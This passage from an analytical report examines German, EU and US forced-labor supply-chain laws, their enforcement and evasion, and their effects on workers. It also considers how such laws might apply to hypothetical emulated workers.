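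The high share of misdirected complaints is understandable, because companies do not have to disclose their suppliers and the government publishes no list of the companies the act covers. A seamstress in Malaysia has no reliable way to find out whether her shirts go to one of them. To lodge a formal complaint, she must also tell BAFA who she is. BAFA can black out parts of the file before the company sees it, but she has to trust it to do so. Members of parliament from the Left party cited a case from April 2025 in which, they said, BAFA turned away five Palestinians because they had not supplied powers of attorney signed with their names. An emulation who wanted to complain would be in a worse position than the seamstress, because she would have to learn who bought her work and then reach a foreign agency from inside a computer that her employer controlled.

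BAFA also carried out 851 checks on its own initiative in 2024. It said in its annual report that the great majority of companies were meeting their duties well or very well. But its routine checks since November 2024 have focused mainly on whether a company analyzes its risks regularly and has a proper policy statement, so a company can pass without the inspectors learning anything about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

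The public figures give little information about punishment. The Bundesregierung's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), an answer to parliament about BAFA's staffing, reports that the agency closed 11 proceedings for fines in the first nine months of 2025 and three in the following eight. It does not give the outcomes, and a closed proceeding may have ended without a fine.

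### How Germany weakened its act without amending it

Germany's conservative-led coalition agreed in 2025 to replace the act and to loosen its requirements in the meantime. The cabinet approved an amendment on September 3, 2025. The Bundestag's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would remove the duty to report, keep the duty to document, and reduce the grounds for fines. Parliament debated it in January 2026 but had not voted on it by August 19, when ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* described the state of the law. Companies still had all their 2023 duties on that date.

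On September 26, 2025, before the vote on the amendment, the economy ministry instructed BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to impose fines only for serious allegations. Companies have been unable to file reports since November 7 because BAFA switched off the online form, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). BAFA's notice *Reporting obligation* states that the government issued its directive in anticipation of the amendment.

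The limit on fines is the more important change. The coalition counts a case as serious only if someone's human rights have actually been violated. A company that never looks for abuse therefore now risks a fine only if abuse happens in its supply chain and somebody discovers it. This removes much of the point of a due diligence law, which is supposed to make companies look for abuse before outsiders find the victims.

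BAFA has also lost most of the people who enforced the act. It had 97 employees working on the act in April 2024, 84 in August 2025, 40 by summer 2026 and 38 when ZDFheute reported in August 2026, although the budget provides for 101 posts. Of the 43 employees BAFA had moved elsewhere by June 2026, 19 were handling subsidies for electric cars. The German government told parliament that the agency had made these transfers on its own responsibility. ZDFheute obtained an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed them.

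The effect is clearer in new inspections than in finished ones. BAFA had expected to carry out about 1,100 routine checks in 2025 but opened 308. In the first five months of 2026, it opened no routine checks and only 13 prompted by tips. It kept closing old cases at nearly the same pace as before, about 40 a month. Of the 164 routine checks it closed between January and May 2026, 14 found a breach. People filed 137 complaints in roughly the first half of the year, and BAFA began 85 investigations but finished only three.

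The government maintains that BAFA fully meets its legal duties. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, told ZDFheute that a staff shortage becomes a rule-of-law problem once it prevents the authorities from ensuring enforcement. Something similar happened in the United States, where Customs stopped far fewer shipments in spring 2025, probably because it was busy with tariffs. In both countries the government could reduce the protection of foreign workers without asking the legislature, and voters had little reason to notice. Like those workers, emulations in a foreign data center would have no vote.

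*Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) reports that in early July 2026 Germany's governing coalition decided to carry over the weakened EU directive into German law "one to one". About 150 companies would then have duties, some 97 percent fewer than under the current act. The coalition aims to make the change by autumn 2026, well ahead of the EU's deadline of July 2028. Companies would therefore have a reason to put off hiring more compliance staff.

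Germany may not be legally free to cut its act as far as the governing coalition wants. The EU directive contains a clause meant to stop countries from using it as grounds for weakening the protection they already have. In *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive nach der Omnibus-I-Richtlinie*, a legal opinion paid for by an alliance of campaign groups, Grabosch (2026) argues that this clause and similar rules of international law limit how far Germany may cut its act. Grabosch also considers it possible that the EU's own cuts were unlawful. No court has ruled on the question.

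### The EU directive before and after the cuts

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 was supposed to put large companies in all 27 member states under the same duties. A directive usually binds companies only after each country writes it into national law, which it must do by a deadline. National authorities then enforce it. In July 2025, the German government knew of no EU countries besides Germany and France with a supply-chain law of this kind (Bundesregierung, 2025).

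The 2024 text went further than the German act in two ways. It applied the full duty to indirect suppliers from the start, so the retailer would have had to consider the cotton farm even if no one had reported abuse there. It also gave victims a right to compensation throughout the EU if a company intentionally or negligently failed to meet its duties and harm resulted. A company would not have been liable for damage caused only by its business partners.

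The European Parliament then approved a set of cuts on December 16, 2025, and the member states' governments approved them on February 24, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The amending law, Directive (EU) 2026/470, took effect on March 18. Most of the changes in the table come from Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, and JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The estimates for Germany come from its statistical office, as reported by the federal government (Bundesregierung).

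| | As passed in 2024 | As cut in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Companies based in Germany | about 800 | about 150 |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | at least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Compensation for victims | common EU rule | each country decides |

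The change to fines is bigger than it looks, because the 2024 text let countries threaten fines above 5 percent, while the new text sets a ceiling. Clifford Chance (2026) also notes that under the new text, a company that deals with its worst problems first cannot be penalized for leaving less significant ones alone, and the EU no longer has to review whether the rules on liability and penalties work. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* adds that where several problems are equally likely or equally severe, companies may start with those involving direct business partners. Both rules on priorities are sensible, since no company can investigate ten thousand suppliers at once. But forced labor often occurs several steps up the chain, and companies will now reach those cases last.

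The European Commission, which proposed the cuts in February 2025, argued mainly that overlapping sustainability rules made European companies less competitive by imposing costs that their American and Chinese rivals did not have. It also worried that large companies were passing the burden on to small suppliers by sending them long questionnaires. It preferred to leave compensation to national law, which already has rules on liability. Germanwatch and Misereor (2026), two German advocacy groups, attribute the cuts to pressure from certain business associations.

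The worry about small suppliers is reasonable, since a workshop with 30 employees may receive a different questionnaire from each customer, and its answers may help nobody. Limiting what large companies can ask for would address this directly, without exempting most large companies. The competitiveness argument is weaker inside the EU than outside it, because the directive also applies to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. A big American or Chinese retailer selling there would face the same duties as a European one. European companies would still be at a disadvantage when selling in Asia or Africa.

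Critics object most strongly to the loss of the common rule on compensation. If a Malaysian factory injures a worker and she sues its German customer in Germany, the court will normally apply Malaysian law because the injury happened in Malaysia. The 2024 text required EU countries to apply their new liability rules even in such cases. Without that requirement, her chances depend on where the customer is based and on the law of the country that failed to protect her. Critics also objected to the speed of the process. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the proposal.

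The new thresholds could miss companies that rely on emulations. A European engineering company might have 60 human employees and buy the rest of its work from 20,000 emulated engineers abroad. Unless the law counted emulations as employees, the company would fall far below the threshold of 5,000 employees, however large its turnover. To cover such companies, a legislature would need to measure them by turnover alone, as the directive already does for foreign companies.

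### The EU's ban on products

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation, which passed in 2024, bans any product made wholly or partly with forced labor at any stage. Unlike a directive, it applies directly in every member state. It covers companies of every size, and goods made inside the EU as well as imports. It also bans exporting such products, so a company that had to take shirts off the German market could not ship them to Brazil. American law is weaker on this point because it lets an importer send detained goods to another country.

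The European Commission leads investigations into suspected forced labor outside the EU, while national authorities lead those into suspected forced labor in their own member states. Anyone may submit information. The Commission and national authorities are supposed to choose cases by the scale and severity of the abuse, the quantity of goods, and how much of the product the forced labor accounts for.

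A case begins with a preliminary phase, in which the authority asks the company what it has done to find and prevent forced labor. The company has 30 working days to reply. The authority then has another 30 to decide whether it has a "substantiated concern", meaning a reasonable indication of forced labor based on verifiable facts. If it does, it opens a formal investigation and can demand further information, usually within 30 to 60 working days. It should aim to finish the investigation within nine months of opening it.

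The authority has to establish that forced labor was used. The European Parliament had wanted companies to prove that goods from high-risk regions were made without it, much as the United States requires for goods from Xinjiang, but gave up the demand in the final negotiations. The EU instead allowed the authority to decide based on whatever other facts it has if a company or a foreign government refuses without good reason to provide information, or deliberately misleads investigators.

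When the authority finds a violation, it bans the product from sale and export and orders the company to withdraw what is already on the market. Customers keep what they have bought. The company has to give perishable goods to charity and recycle the rest, or make it unusable if recycling is impossible. If only one replaceable part was made with forced labor, such as a car's seat covers, the company has to dispose of only that part. The company can later get the ban lifted by showing that it has removed forced labor from its supply chain.

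Under the regulation, if the loss of a product would disrupt supplies critical to the EU, the authority may order the company to withhold the product for a limited time instead of disposing of it, while the company tries to end the forced labor. America's old exception for goods in demand arose from the same pressure, but the EU provision is much narrower because the company still cannot sell the product while the forced labor continues.

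Much will depend on how authorities assess evidence. The regulation gave the Commission until June 14, 2026 to issue guidelines on this and on how companies should search for forced labor, repair the harm and leave a supplier responsibly. The Commission also had until then to set up a public database of regions and products with a high risk of forced labor, including forced labor organized by governments. The database helps authorities decide where to look. Unlike the American entity list, it does not name companies or shift the burden of proof to importers.

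### The same solar panels in both systems

If American customs officers suspect that the polysilicon in the solar panels from Vietnam came from a government labor program in Xinjiang, they can detain the panels and keep them out unless the importer proves otherwise.

In the EU, the Commission would first write to the importer and wait for its answer. The two preliminary steps take up to 60 working days, or about three months, and a full investigation would probably bring the total to a year. The importer could keep selling the panels throughout. Commission officials could inspect the factory in Xinjiang only if the company agreed and the Chinese government did not object, so they would most likely never see it and would have to rely on satellite images, company records, official Chinese documents and testimony from people who had left. If China or the supplier refused to answer questions,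 the rule on obstruction would let the Commission decide on that evidence.

The Commission might well decide correctly, but its decision would cover only the products in that case. If another importer used polysilicon from the same region in different panels, the Commission would need to establish the facts again, though it could reuse much of the evidence. An American officer can apply the presumption to both importers the same day. This difference is large for state-imposed forced labor, where one government program may supply workers to hundreds of factories.

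The European procedure is fairer to a supplier that treats its workers well in a bad region, because it presumes the supplier innocent until someone shows otherwise. This matters little in Xinjiang, where independent inspectors cannot work, but it could help a decent employer of emulations in a permissive country. The rule on obstruction would apply to an employer that refused to let foreign inspectors examine its computers, though the Commission would still need some facts about what happened inside them.

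## Do the bans keep the goods out, and how are they evaded?

American bans have kept out many goods that used to come directly from Xinjiang. They have been much less effective against Xinjiang materials in goods finished in other countries, and producers can still sell to buyers outside the United States. Almost all of the evidence is about the United States, because the EU's product ban does not apply until December 2027.

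### What happened to trade

*Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains* (Greenfield, Sytsma and colleagues, 2025) studied the Uyghur Act for DHS, using trade and supply-chain models and interviews. Direct imports from Xinjiang dropped steeply between the signing of the act in December 2021 and early 2023, according to CSIS. For at-risk goods from China as a whole, FreightWaves' *US imports high percentage of goods made with forced labor* reports that the value of direct imports fell by about 12 percent on average and that prices may have risen by about 4 percent. These figures would mean the quantity fell by about 15 percent. But Greenfield and colleagues found that importers were "not necessarily succeeding beyond their most-direct relationships". Complex products such as cars were especially likely to contain Xinjiang materials from further up the chain.

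Imports from China could also have fallen because of tariffs or the pandemic. Maystadt, Tsang and Van Biesebroeck (2026), in *Tracing Sanctions through the Value Chain*, tried to isolate the effect of the ban on Xinjiang cotton, which Customs imposed through two orders in December 2020 and January 2021, before the Uyghur Act existed. The researchers used monthly trade data from 2019 to 2022 to compare China's exports of cotton goods to the United States with its exports of the same goods to other countries, and with its exports of cotton-free textiles. If sales of Chinese cotton shirts fall in the United States but not in Brazil, and sales of Chinese polyester shirts fall in neither, the ban is the likely cause.

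One study found that the value of China's cotton exports to the United States fell by 19 percent where trade continued, and that the chance of a product being exported there at all fell by 4 percent. The fall was largest for the Chinese provinces that bought the most from Xinjiang, as one would expect if the ban caused it.

The ban may have kept out more Xinjiang cotton than the 19 percent fall in exports suggests. Xinjiang grows about 90 percent of China's cotton, but a Chinese factory could keep its American customers by switching to imported cotton. CSIS reports that shipping records show many Chinese and Vietnamese yarn makers buying more cotton from the United States, India, Egypt and Australia.

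Lu and Delaye (2024), in *How Has the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Affected U.S. Apparel Import*, estimated that the act cut U.S. imports of Chinese cotton clothing by the equivalent of about 350 million square meters of fabric a year. Imports also fell by about 81 million square meters from Vietnam, 51 million from Bangladesh and 20 million from the countries in a Central American trade agreement with the United States. The estimates use annual figures from 2010 to 2023 and allow for the pandemic, each country's total clothing sales to the United States and other factors.

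The Central American result is odd, because clothing from that region mostly contains cotton from the Americas, and Lu and Delaye had thought the act might increase the region's sales. American shoppers may have turned away from cotton in 2022 and 2023, in which case the estimates for Asia are probably too high as well. The study has only two years of data since the act, which is too little to rule this out.

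The largest reported fall in imports is in vinyl flooring, which is made from PVC, a plastic. Xinjiang produces about a tenth of the world's PVC. CSIS reports that imports of vinyl flooring fell by 48 percent in a year after Customs began detaining shipments in March 2023. DHS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the same percentage for "PVC products" over the 12 months before July 2024, so it is unclear which goods and months the figure covers. The figure also includes any fall in demand from home building and renovation. But shipping records show that the industry stopped buying directly from Xinjiang, and flooring executives confirmed this.

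Importers seem to respond to enforcement more than to the law itself. In 2022, researchers revealed that a major German carmaker's supply chain included a Chinese auto parts maker linked to state labor transfers. The carmaker reported the problem to Customs only after the government put the supplier on the entity list in December 2023. Customs let the carmaker hold the affected cars in port while it replaced the part. According to CSIS, Congress soon reported that other companies appeared to have imported cars with parts from the same supplier without admitting it.

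If importers respond mainly to enforcement, weaker enforcement should let goods back in, and some evidence suggests it has. According to Reisboard's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, the testing company Oritain reported in May 2026 that exposure to banned cotton among 40 companies had returned to its pre-act level. Oritain sells such tests, so it benefits when companies worry about their cotton, and 40 companies are a small part of the industry. But the finding fits the fall in detentions in 2025 and the shift of compliance staff from forced labor to tariffs.

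### Ways around the ban

The most important way to evade the ban is probably to finish the goods in a third country. A shirt sewn in Bangladesh from Chinese fabric arrives as a Bangladeshi product. The American ban still covers it if the cotton came from Xinjiang, but someone has to discover that. In *Disentangling the Knot*, Carlson and Weaver (2022) estimated how much Xinjiang cotton entered each country's yarn, fabric and clothing. They found that American imports containing Xinjiang cotton had declined as buyers moved away from China. However, exports from third countries probably remained "a significant channel" for the cotton, because those countries import so much Chinese yarn and fabric.

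Maystadt and colleagues similarly found that a country's use of Chinese cotton was only very weakly related to how much American imports from it fell. If the ban worked well on goods made in third countries, imports should have fallen most from the countries that use the most Chinese cotton. Xinjiang cotton may have kept coming in through these countries, or their mills may have switched to other cotton for American orders, so that their sales didn't need to fall. The shipping records support the second explanation for some mills, but they cannot show how common this switch was.

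Many importers would not know which explanation applied to their shirts. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 68 percent of companies said they reviewed no further up the supply chain than their suppliers' suppliers. A clothing company that stops there may know who sewed a shirt and who wove the fabric, but not who spun the yarn or grew the cotton. The hypothetical engineer's machine designs would reach a banning country in much the same way.

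Commodity traders can make it impossible to trace a product's origin. CSIS reports that PVC increasingly moves through traders and logistics firms that reveal little about where they got it. A trader might buy PVC from three plants, one of them in Xinjiang, and mix it before selling it to a flooring factory in Vietnam. The factory could have genuine invoices for everything it bought and still be unable to tell which planks contained Xinjiang plastic. The US government has responded to this problem in cotton by adding traders to the entity list.

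A company can also get around the entity list by changing its name or owner. Some companies have sold their plants in Xinjiang, and others have dissolved the subsidiary that the government listed. CSIS found that these plants sometimes keep running under new names or owners, and sometimes still supply the company that sold them. The regional presumption still applies to goods from a plant in Xinjiang, but goods from a plant elsewhere in China may escape the presumption until the task force learns the plant's new name and lists it.

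Small parcels were a simpler way around the ban. Until the government suspended its exemption for low-value packages in 2025, an online shop could mail a dress of Xinjiang cotton to an American customer with little paperwork. Importing the dress was still illegal, because the act has no exception for small amounts. By 2024, DHS was stepping up enforcement against Xinjiang cotton in such parcels. Debevoise's *Trump Administration Issues 2025 UFLPA Strategy and Related Updates* (2025) describes the suspension as addressing a major enforcement problem, but officers still have to pick out suspicious parcels from a very large number.

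China's government has made evasion harder to detect. Reisboard reports that a 2025 update to China's law against foreign sanctions lets the government restrict data transfers to those who help impose sanctions, and that rules from spring 2026 limit the collection of supply-chain information. On August 5, 2026, China banned its citizens and organizations from dealing with six American groups that trace supply chains, audit labor conditions or work on human rights, according to Textalks' *China sanctions six US traceability and due-diligence groups*. One of the six, Applied DNA Sciences, authenticates cotton by its DNA. Many companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges have also stopped naming their customers and suppliers.

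Under the American law, this kind of secrecy helps an evader whose goods Customs has not yet connected to Xinjiang. Once Customs has detained a shipment, however, missing records count against the importer, so an honest importer may lose its goods if its Chinese supplier is afraid to share documents.

### Testing the material itself

Because documents can be false or missing, Customs also tests some goods to check where they came from. Rainwater contains small amounts of heavier forms, or isotopes, of hydrogen and oxygen, in proportions that vary with temperature, altitude and distance from the sea. A cotton or tomato plant takes up local water as it grows, so the isotopes in its fibers or fruit reflect where it was grown. A laboratory measures these and other isotopes in a sample and compares them with those in samples of known origin.

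The comparison can provide strong evidence that a label is false, but it is less good at proving exactly where something came from, because distant places with similar climates and soils can give similar results. The laboratory also needs good reference samples, and foreign researchers cannot freely collect new ones in Xinjiang. Yarn blended from cotton grown in two places may give a result between the two, which could look like cotton from a third. The water record is also of little use for minerals such as silicon, because they are not grown.

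Isotope tests also cannot detect working conditions. Cotton from the same field gives the same result whether a prisoner or a well-paid machine operator harvested it. This does not matter under the Uyghur Act, because a Xinjiang origin is enough to stop a shipment. The test would be much less useful for a ban that required evidence about a particular employer.

The BBC ran isotope tests on tomato paste from shops in Britain, the EU and the United States. CSIS reports that the tests found Chinese tomatoes in paste labeled as Italian in British and European shops, and that the BBC then traced the supply chain to Xinjiang. An undercover reporter investigating an Italian supplier also documented tomatoes bought from a Xinjiang company, with a production date of 2023. One retailer admitted that it had briefly bought Chinese tomatoes the year before. None of the "Italian" paste tested in the United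 States contained Chinese tomatoes.

CSIS concludes that the American ban apparently forced suppliers to change what they sent to the United States. This is plausible, because tomatoes have been a priority for American enforcement since the January 2021 order that covered both cotton and tomatoes. But the BBC had no American samples from before the ban, and American shops may always have bought from different Italian companies. The tests are much stronger evidence that Xinjiang tomatoes were still on sale in Europe than that the law kept them out of America.

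### Solar panels and separate supply lines

A producer can also obey the ban by sending the United States only goods made without forced labor and selling goods made with it in other markets. This breaks no American law, but it defeats much of the ban's purpose.

The solar industry is the clearest example. Manufacturers smelt quartz into metallurgical-grade silicon, purify that into polysilicon, slice the polysilicon into wafers, make the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels. In October 2020 the industry acknowledged that it depended unusually heavily on Xinjiang. The largest American solar association told its members to move their supply chains out of the region immediately.

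Much of the industry did change its suppliers, according to CSIS, which relies on a June 2025 report by Bernreuter Research, a polysilicon market research firm. Two of the three major polysilicon makers outside China had deliberately moved their sourcing away from Xinjiang by 2023, and by 2025 all three very likely bought no raw materials from China. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to 24.8 percent.

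The last figure is Xinjiang's share of a growing world polysilicon capacity. If world capacity grew by more than about two-thirds in those years, which is quite likely because solar manufacturing expanded very quickly, Xinjiang's own capacity grew too. The fall in its share shows that companies chose to build new plants elsewhere, and the ban may have influenced them. It does not show that fewer people in Xinjiang were working in polysilicon plants.

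Bernreuter also found that the leading Chinese panel makers had "established separate production lines" for the United States, using polysilicon from outside China. The same companies could keep using Xinjiang polysilicon in panels for other countries. Some Xinjiang polysilicon may still enter the Southeast Asian factories that supply the United States, inside wafers and cells from China.

The larger risk is now one step earlier in the supply chain, in the metallurgical-grade silicon used to make polysilicon. While Xinjiang's share of polysilicon capacity fell, its share of China's metallurgical-grade silicon rose to 53 percent. A polysilicon plant in another Chinese province can therefore appear free of forced labor and still buy its silicon from Xinjiang. The American ban covers this silicon too, but CSIS found that enforcement had shifted the production of polysilicon and apparently not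 of metallurgical-grade silicon. The companies that make metallurgical-grade silicon are further from the American importer and can sell to many buyers who never export to the United States.

Subsidies also helped remove forced-labor goods from the American supply. According to DHS, American polysilicon makers reported signing more than $7 billion in long-term sales agreements and investing more than $575 million in new capacity. CSIS attributes part of the industry's expansion outside Xinjiang to tax incentives that the Trump administration has since decided to end. It also reports that some companies have stopped production or construction in the United States. If polysilicon made without forced labor becomes scarcer, compliance will cost importers more, and Congress may face pressure to restore something like the old exception for goods in demand.

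### Where the refused goods go

Some of the goods that the United States turns away go to other countries instead. In KPMG's 2023 survey, 45 percent of companies that had a shipment stopped under the Uyghur Act said they re-exported it. CSIS also points to new cargo flights from Xinjiang to Europe and to Chinese statistics showing that the region's exports had grown. In *An International Blueprint for Forced Labor Import Bans*, Murphy (2026) warns that countries without bans will increasingly become "dumping grounds" for goods that others reject.

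Pockell-Wilson (2026), in *Redirected Risk*, a study for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, looked for this effect in Australia and Japan, which have no such bans. In 2024, Australia imported about $4.8 billion and Japan about $6.7 billion of Chinese goods in categories with a high risk of Uyghur forced labor. Pockell-Wilson acknowledges that these totals include many goods made by free workers. The study also found that American imports of Chinese aluminum fell sharply after 2022, while Australian and Japanese imports dipped in 2023 and then recovered. American tariffs on Chinese aluminum could explain part of the difference. The comparison suggests that the American ban did not change what Chinese producers sold to Australia and Japan, but it cannot show that they diverted goods there.

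Evidence from cotton, however, suggests that a ban can reduce purchases in countries that have not joined it. Maystadt and colleagues found that the EU's cotton-related imports from China also fell significantly after the American ban, although the EU had no ban of its own. They ruled out lower prices and European companies' wish to protect their access to the American market as explanations. They think the most likely reason is that the companies feared for their reputations. The effect is probably stronger for clothing brands, whose customers have heard about Xinjiang cotton, than for companies that buy aluminum or silicon.

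The evidence supports the claim that a ban can reduce one country's imports of goods made with forced labor, but it is much weaker on whether a ban reduces the total amount of forced labor. In 2021 the United States bought about 23 percent, by value, of the world's direct imports of goods that forced workers may have made. Other countries bought the rest, and producers also sell at home.

An employer of emulations could set up separate supply lines more cheaply than a solar company, which has to find another source of polysilicon and run another production line. Suppose the engineering firm's customers in the banning country need 100 engineers. The firm could make 100 new copies of the engineer, let them rest and never threaten them, and sell only their work to those customers. The original 1,000 copies would go on working under threat of deletion for everyone else. A ban based only on who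 did each piece of work would protect none of those 1,000.

A legislature could ban all work from any firm that mistreats any of its copies. The American entity list already treats a listed company's goods this way. A firm might evade such a ban by moving its well-treated copies to a new company, so the ban would also have to cover companies under common ownership.

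## Do the bans improve the treatment of workers?

Import bans have sometimes improved workers' treatment considerably, mostly where a private employer was responsible and wanted to keep its American customers. Such an employer can often get a ban lifted if it repairs the harm, for example by repaying fees and wages. A government that organizes forced labor for political reasons has less reason to stop for the sake of exports, and Xinjiang's labor programs have grown since the American ban. Workers can also lose their jobs because of a ban. If the worker is an emulation, her employer might delete her, which could be much worse than unemployment.

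### Top Glove

Top Glove, a Malaysian company, is the world's largest maker of rubber gloves. Like much of the industry, it relied on migrants who had paid agents to get their jobs. Workers who borrow to pay these fees may be unable to leave until they have earned the money back. Top Glove promised in 2019 to end the practice, but Nepali workers said that agents in their country still demanded fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Malaysian rubber glove company hit by U.S. ban increases payments* (2020).

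On July 15, 2020, during the pandemic, Customs issued a withhold release order against Top Glove's gloves. In August the company offered to repay workers $12.8 million, which labor activists dismissed as paltry. It also hired the consultancy Impactt, which interviewed 1,100 migrant workers remotely and found critical problems under 10 of the International Labour Organization's 11 indicators of forced labor. On Impactt's advice, Top Glove more than doubled its offer. By April 2021 it had repaid over $36.3 million to 12,676 current and former workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Example in Action*. That averages about $2,900 each. Customs let the gloves back in in September 2021, almost 14 months after the order.

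The order was very probably the cause. The Remedy Project (2023), an organization that studies redress for exploited workers, reports that Top Glove counted more than 100 outside audits before the order. One of its factories received an "A" in December 2019 under a widely used auditing scheme, but after the order the scheme's operator cut the grade to a "D" because the audit lacked supporting evidence. The first repayments came less than four weeks after the order. In spring 2021, Customs used the continuing ban to make Top Glove do further work on workers' confiscated identity documents and compensate recruits whom pandemic restrictions had kept from traveling to Malaysia.

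Top Glove could easily afford this, because demand for gloves was so high that its pre-tax profit quadrupled in the financial year after the order. A poorer company might have closed or given up on American customers. The repayments mostly returned the workers' own money. Top Glove did set up a fund to settle claims from people it had subjected to forced labor, but it has not reported how many claims it received or whether it paid any.

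Repaying fees does not necessarily end forced labor either. YTY, another Malaysian glove maker, announced in June 2021 that it had finished repaying its workers. Seven months later Customs blocked its gloves, citing abuses including threats, withheld identity documents and excessive overtime.

### Other private employers

Kotecha (2024), in *How Import Bans Affect Access to Remedy*, summarizes a Remedy Project study that examined nine American cases, including Top Glove's, and interviewed 53 workers and others affected. In two cases, Customs lifted the order after deciding that the company had not used forced labor. In the other seven, only Top Glove and the palm oil producer Sime Darby clearly gave money to individual workers. Four cases led to changes such as new recruitment policies or better housing, without clear evidence that anyone received redress for past abuse. The researchers found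 no clear evidence of any remediation in the remaining case, which involved Malawian tobacco.

The companies that did pay workers paid substantial amounts. Malaysian glove and palm oil companies committed more than $115.4 million to nearly 82,000 migrant workers, or about $1,400 per worker, in response to bans or the threat of them. The effects sometimes reached beyond the company. After Customs blocked fish from the *Da Wang*, a fishing vessel with a Taiwanese crew operator, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with exploiting and abusing the crew. Taiwan also raised the monthly minimum wage for foreign crews on distant-water vessels by $100, partly because of the bans.

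Malawi's case shows that a company may have to do little to be exempted from a ban. Customs blocked the country's tobacco in November 2019 and exempted two large buyers within nine months because they already had programs for managing the risk of forced labor. The Remedy Project later interviewed 30 tenant farmers who grew tobacco for those two buyers or a third. They reported no improvement in their working conditions since 2019. Some had borrowed from their landlords at 100 percent interest for the season, and some tenants went home with no money after deductions. Thirty farmers cannot represent the whole industry, but their accounts make the exemptions hard to justify.

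Part of the weakness is that Customs, before lifting an order, normally asks for evidence that the indicators of forced labor are no longer present but does not explicitly require redress for the people who suffered. Companies therefore tend to rewrite their policies and commission audits, and in at least three of the seven cases workers' accounts did not match what the company had reported. An employer could also satisfy this test by replacing its mistreated workers and treating the new ones well.

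The nine cases probably make bans look more effective than they are, because The Remedy Project mainly chose cases in which someone had tried to address the problem. A company that ignored an order and sold its goods elsewhere was unlikely to be included. The review is good evidence that a ban can produce large repayments, but it cannot show how often this happens.

### Xinjiang

A government can protect its companies from the cost of a ban. The best evidence comes from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned paramilitary conglomerate that governs parts of the region and runs prisons, farms and labor transfer programs. The United States began sanctioning it in July 2020. *Targeting the Corps* (Maystadt, Tsang and colleagues, 2024) compares the share prices of companies connected to the Corps with those of companies not under sanctions. Returns on the connected companies'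 shares were 1 to 2 percent lower when the sanctions began. CSIS reports that this reduced their market value by 905 million RMB, or about $129 million.

The companies' accounts showed less damage. Their inventories grew, which suggests they had trouble selling their goods, but Maystadt and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on profitability, size or liquidity. After the sanctions, the companies paid less for credit, paid less tax and received larger subsidies, so the Chinese state and its banks bore part of the cost. The sanctions included financial measures as well as import restrictions, so the study does not isolate the effect of an import ban.

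Some other companies suffered more. CSIS describes a cotton textile company that lost 365 million yuan in 2022, after American brands canceled orders. Operating income at Xinjiang's state-owned PVC producer fell for three successive years, to about half its 2021 level. China's housing slump also reduced demand for PVC in those years, so the ban can explain only part of the decline. In March 2025 Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary called American sanctions one of the biggest challenges to the region's development. A few companies have said they refuse workers from the government's programs, presumably to keep their foreign customers.

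But the programs have grown. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, a campaign group, counts 3.03 million labor transfers in 2022 and 3.05 million in just the first three quarters of 2023. These are "person-times", so someone transferred twice in a year counts twice. Victims of Communism's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* gives a record 3.4 million for 2025, but this figure is less certain because the government stopped publishing the statistic after 2023. The whistleblower, named Zhang, also testified that from early 2023 the authorities detained people who failed to take part in transfers for up to 15 days. China denies that there is any forced labor in Xinjiang, and its commerce ministry repeated the denial in August 2026, according to CNA's *China's Commerce Ministry denies US accusation of forced labour in Xinjiang* (2026).

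Other forms of repression have eased. CSIS reports that the number of people in detention has fallen by hundreds of thousands and that the authorities have removed some checkpoints. It thinks economic pressure from the Uyghur Act probably contributed. But the Coalition cites research that the government closed or repurposed many internment camps while expanding labor transfers, which became its main way of imposing forced labor. Some people may have left a camp for a factory they were not free to leave, which would probably be an improvement for them but is not what Congress intended.

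Nobody can say with confidence how the ban has affected Uyghur workers, because researchers cannot interview them freely. CSIS warns against claiming definitively that the ban has helped, harmed or made no difference, and acknowledges that the pressure may even have led the government to rely more on labor transfers. The Corps exists mainly to keep the region under control and has long lost money, so lost exports are unlikely to change its purpose. Reisboard's *Xinjiang Dealmaking Overcomes Sanctions Deterrent* reports that the Corps has also signed foreign investment deals since 2025 and openly courts investors.

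Governments sometimes give way when little is at stake for them. In 2022 labor groups asked Customs to block fishing nets from two Thai companies, after former prisoners said officers had beaten inmates who missed net-making quotas. Thailand committed to stop making nets in prisons, and Customs never had to issue an order. The Thai government had far less at stake in prison nets than China's government has in controlling Xinjiang.

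### Uzbek cotton

Uzbekistan is the most important case of a government ending large-scale forced labor. For decades it forced people to pick cotton each autumn, at first including schoolchildren and later mostly students, teachers, doctors and other public employees. The Cotton Campaign, a coalition of labor and human rights groups, called for a boycott, and more than 300 brands and retailers eventually pledged not to knowingly use Uzbek cotton. The pledge was voluntary, and the United States never issued a withhold release order against the country's cotton.

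International Labour Organization monitors estimated that the authorities had forced 6.8 percent of cotton pickers, or about 170,000 people, to work in 2018. By the 2021 harvest the share had fallen to about 1 percent. The organization reported in March 2022 that systematic forced labor had ended, and Uzbek Forum for Human Rights, which ran its own monitoring, likewise found none imposed by the central government. The Cotton Campaign then ended its call for a boycott.

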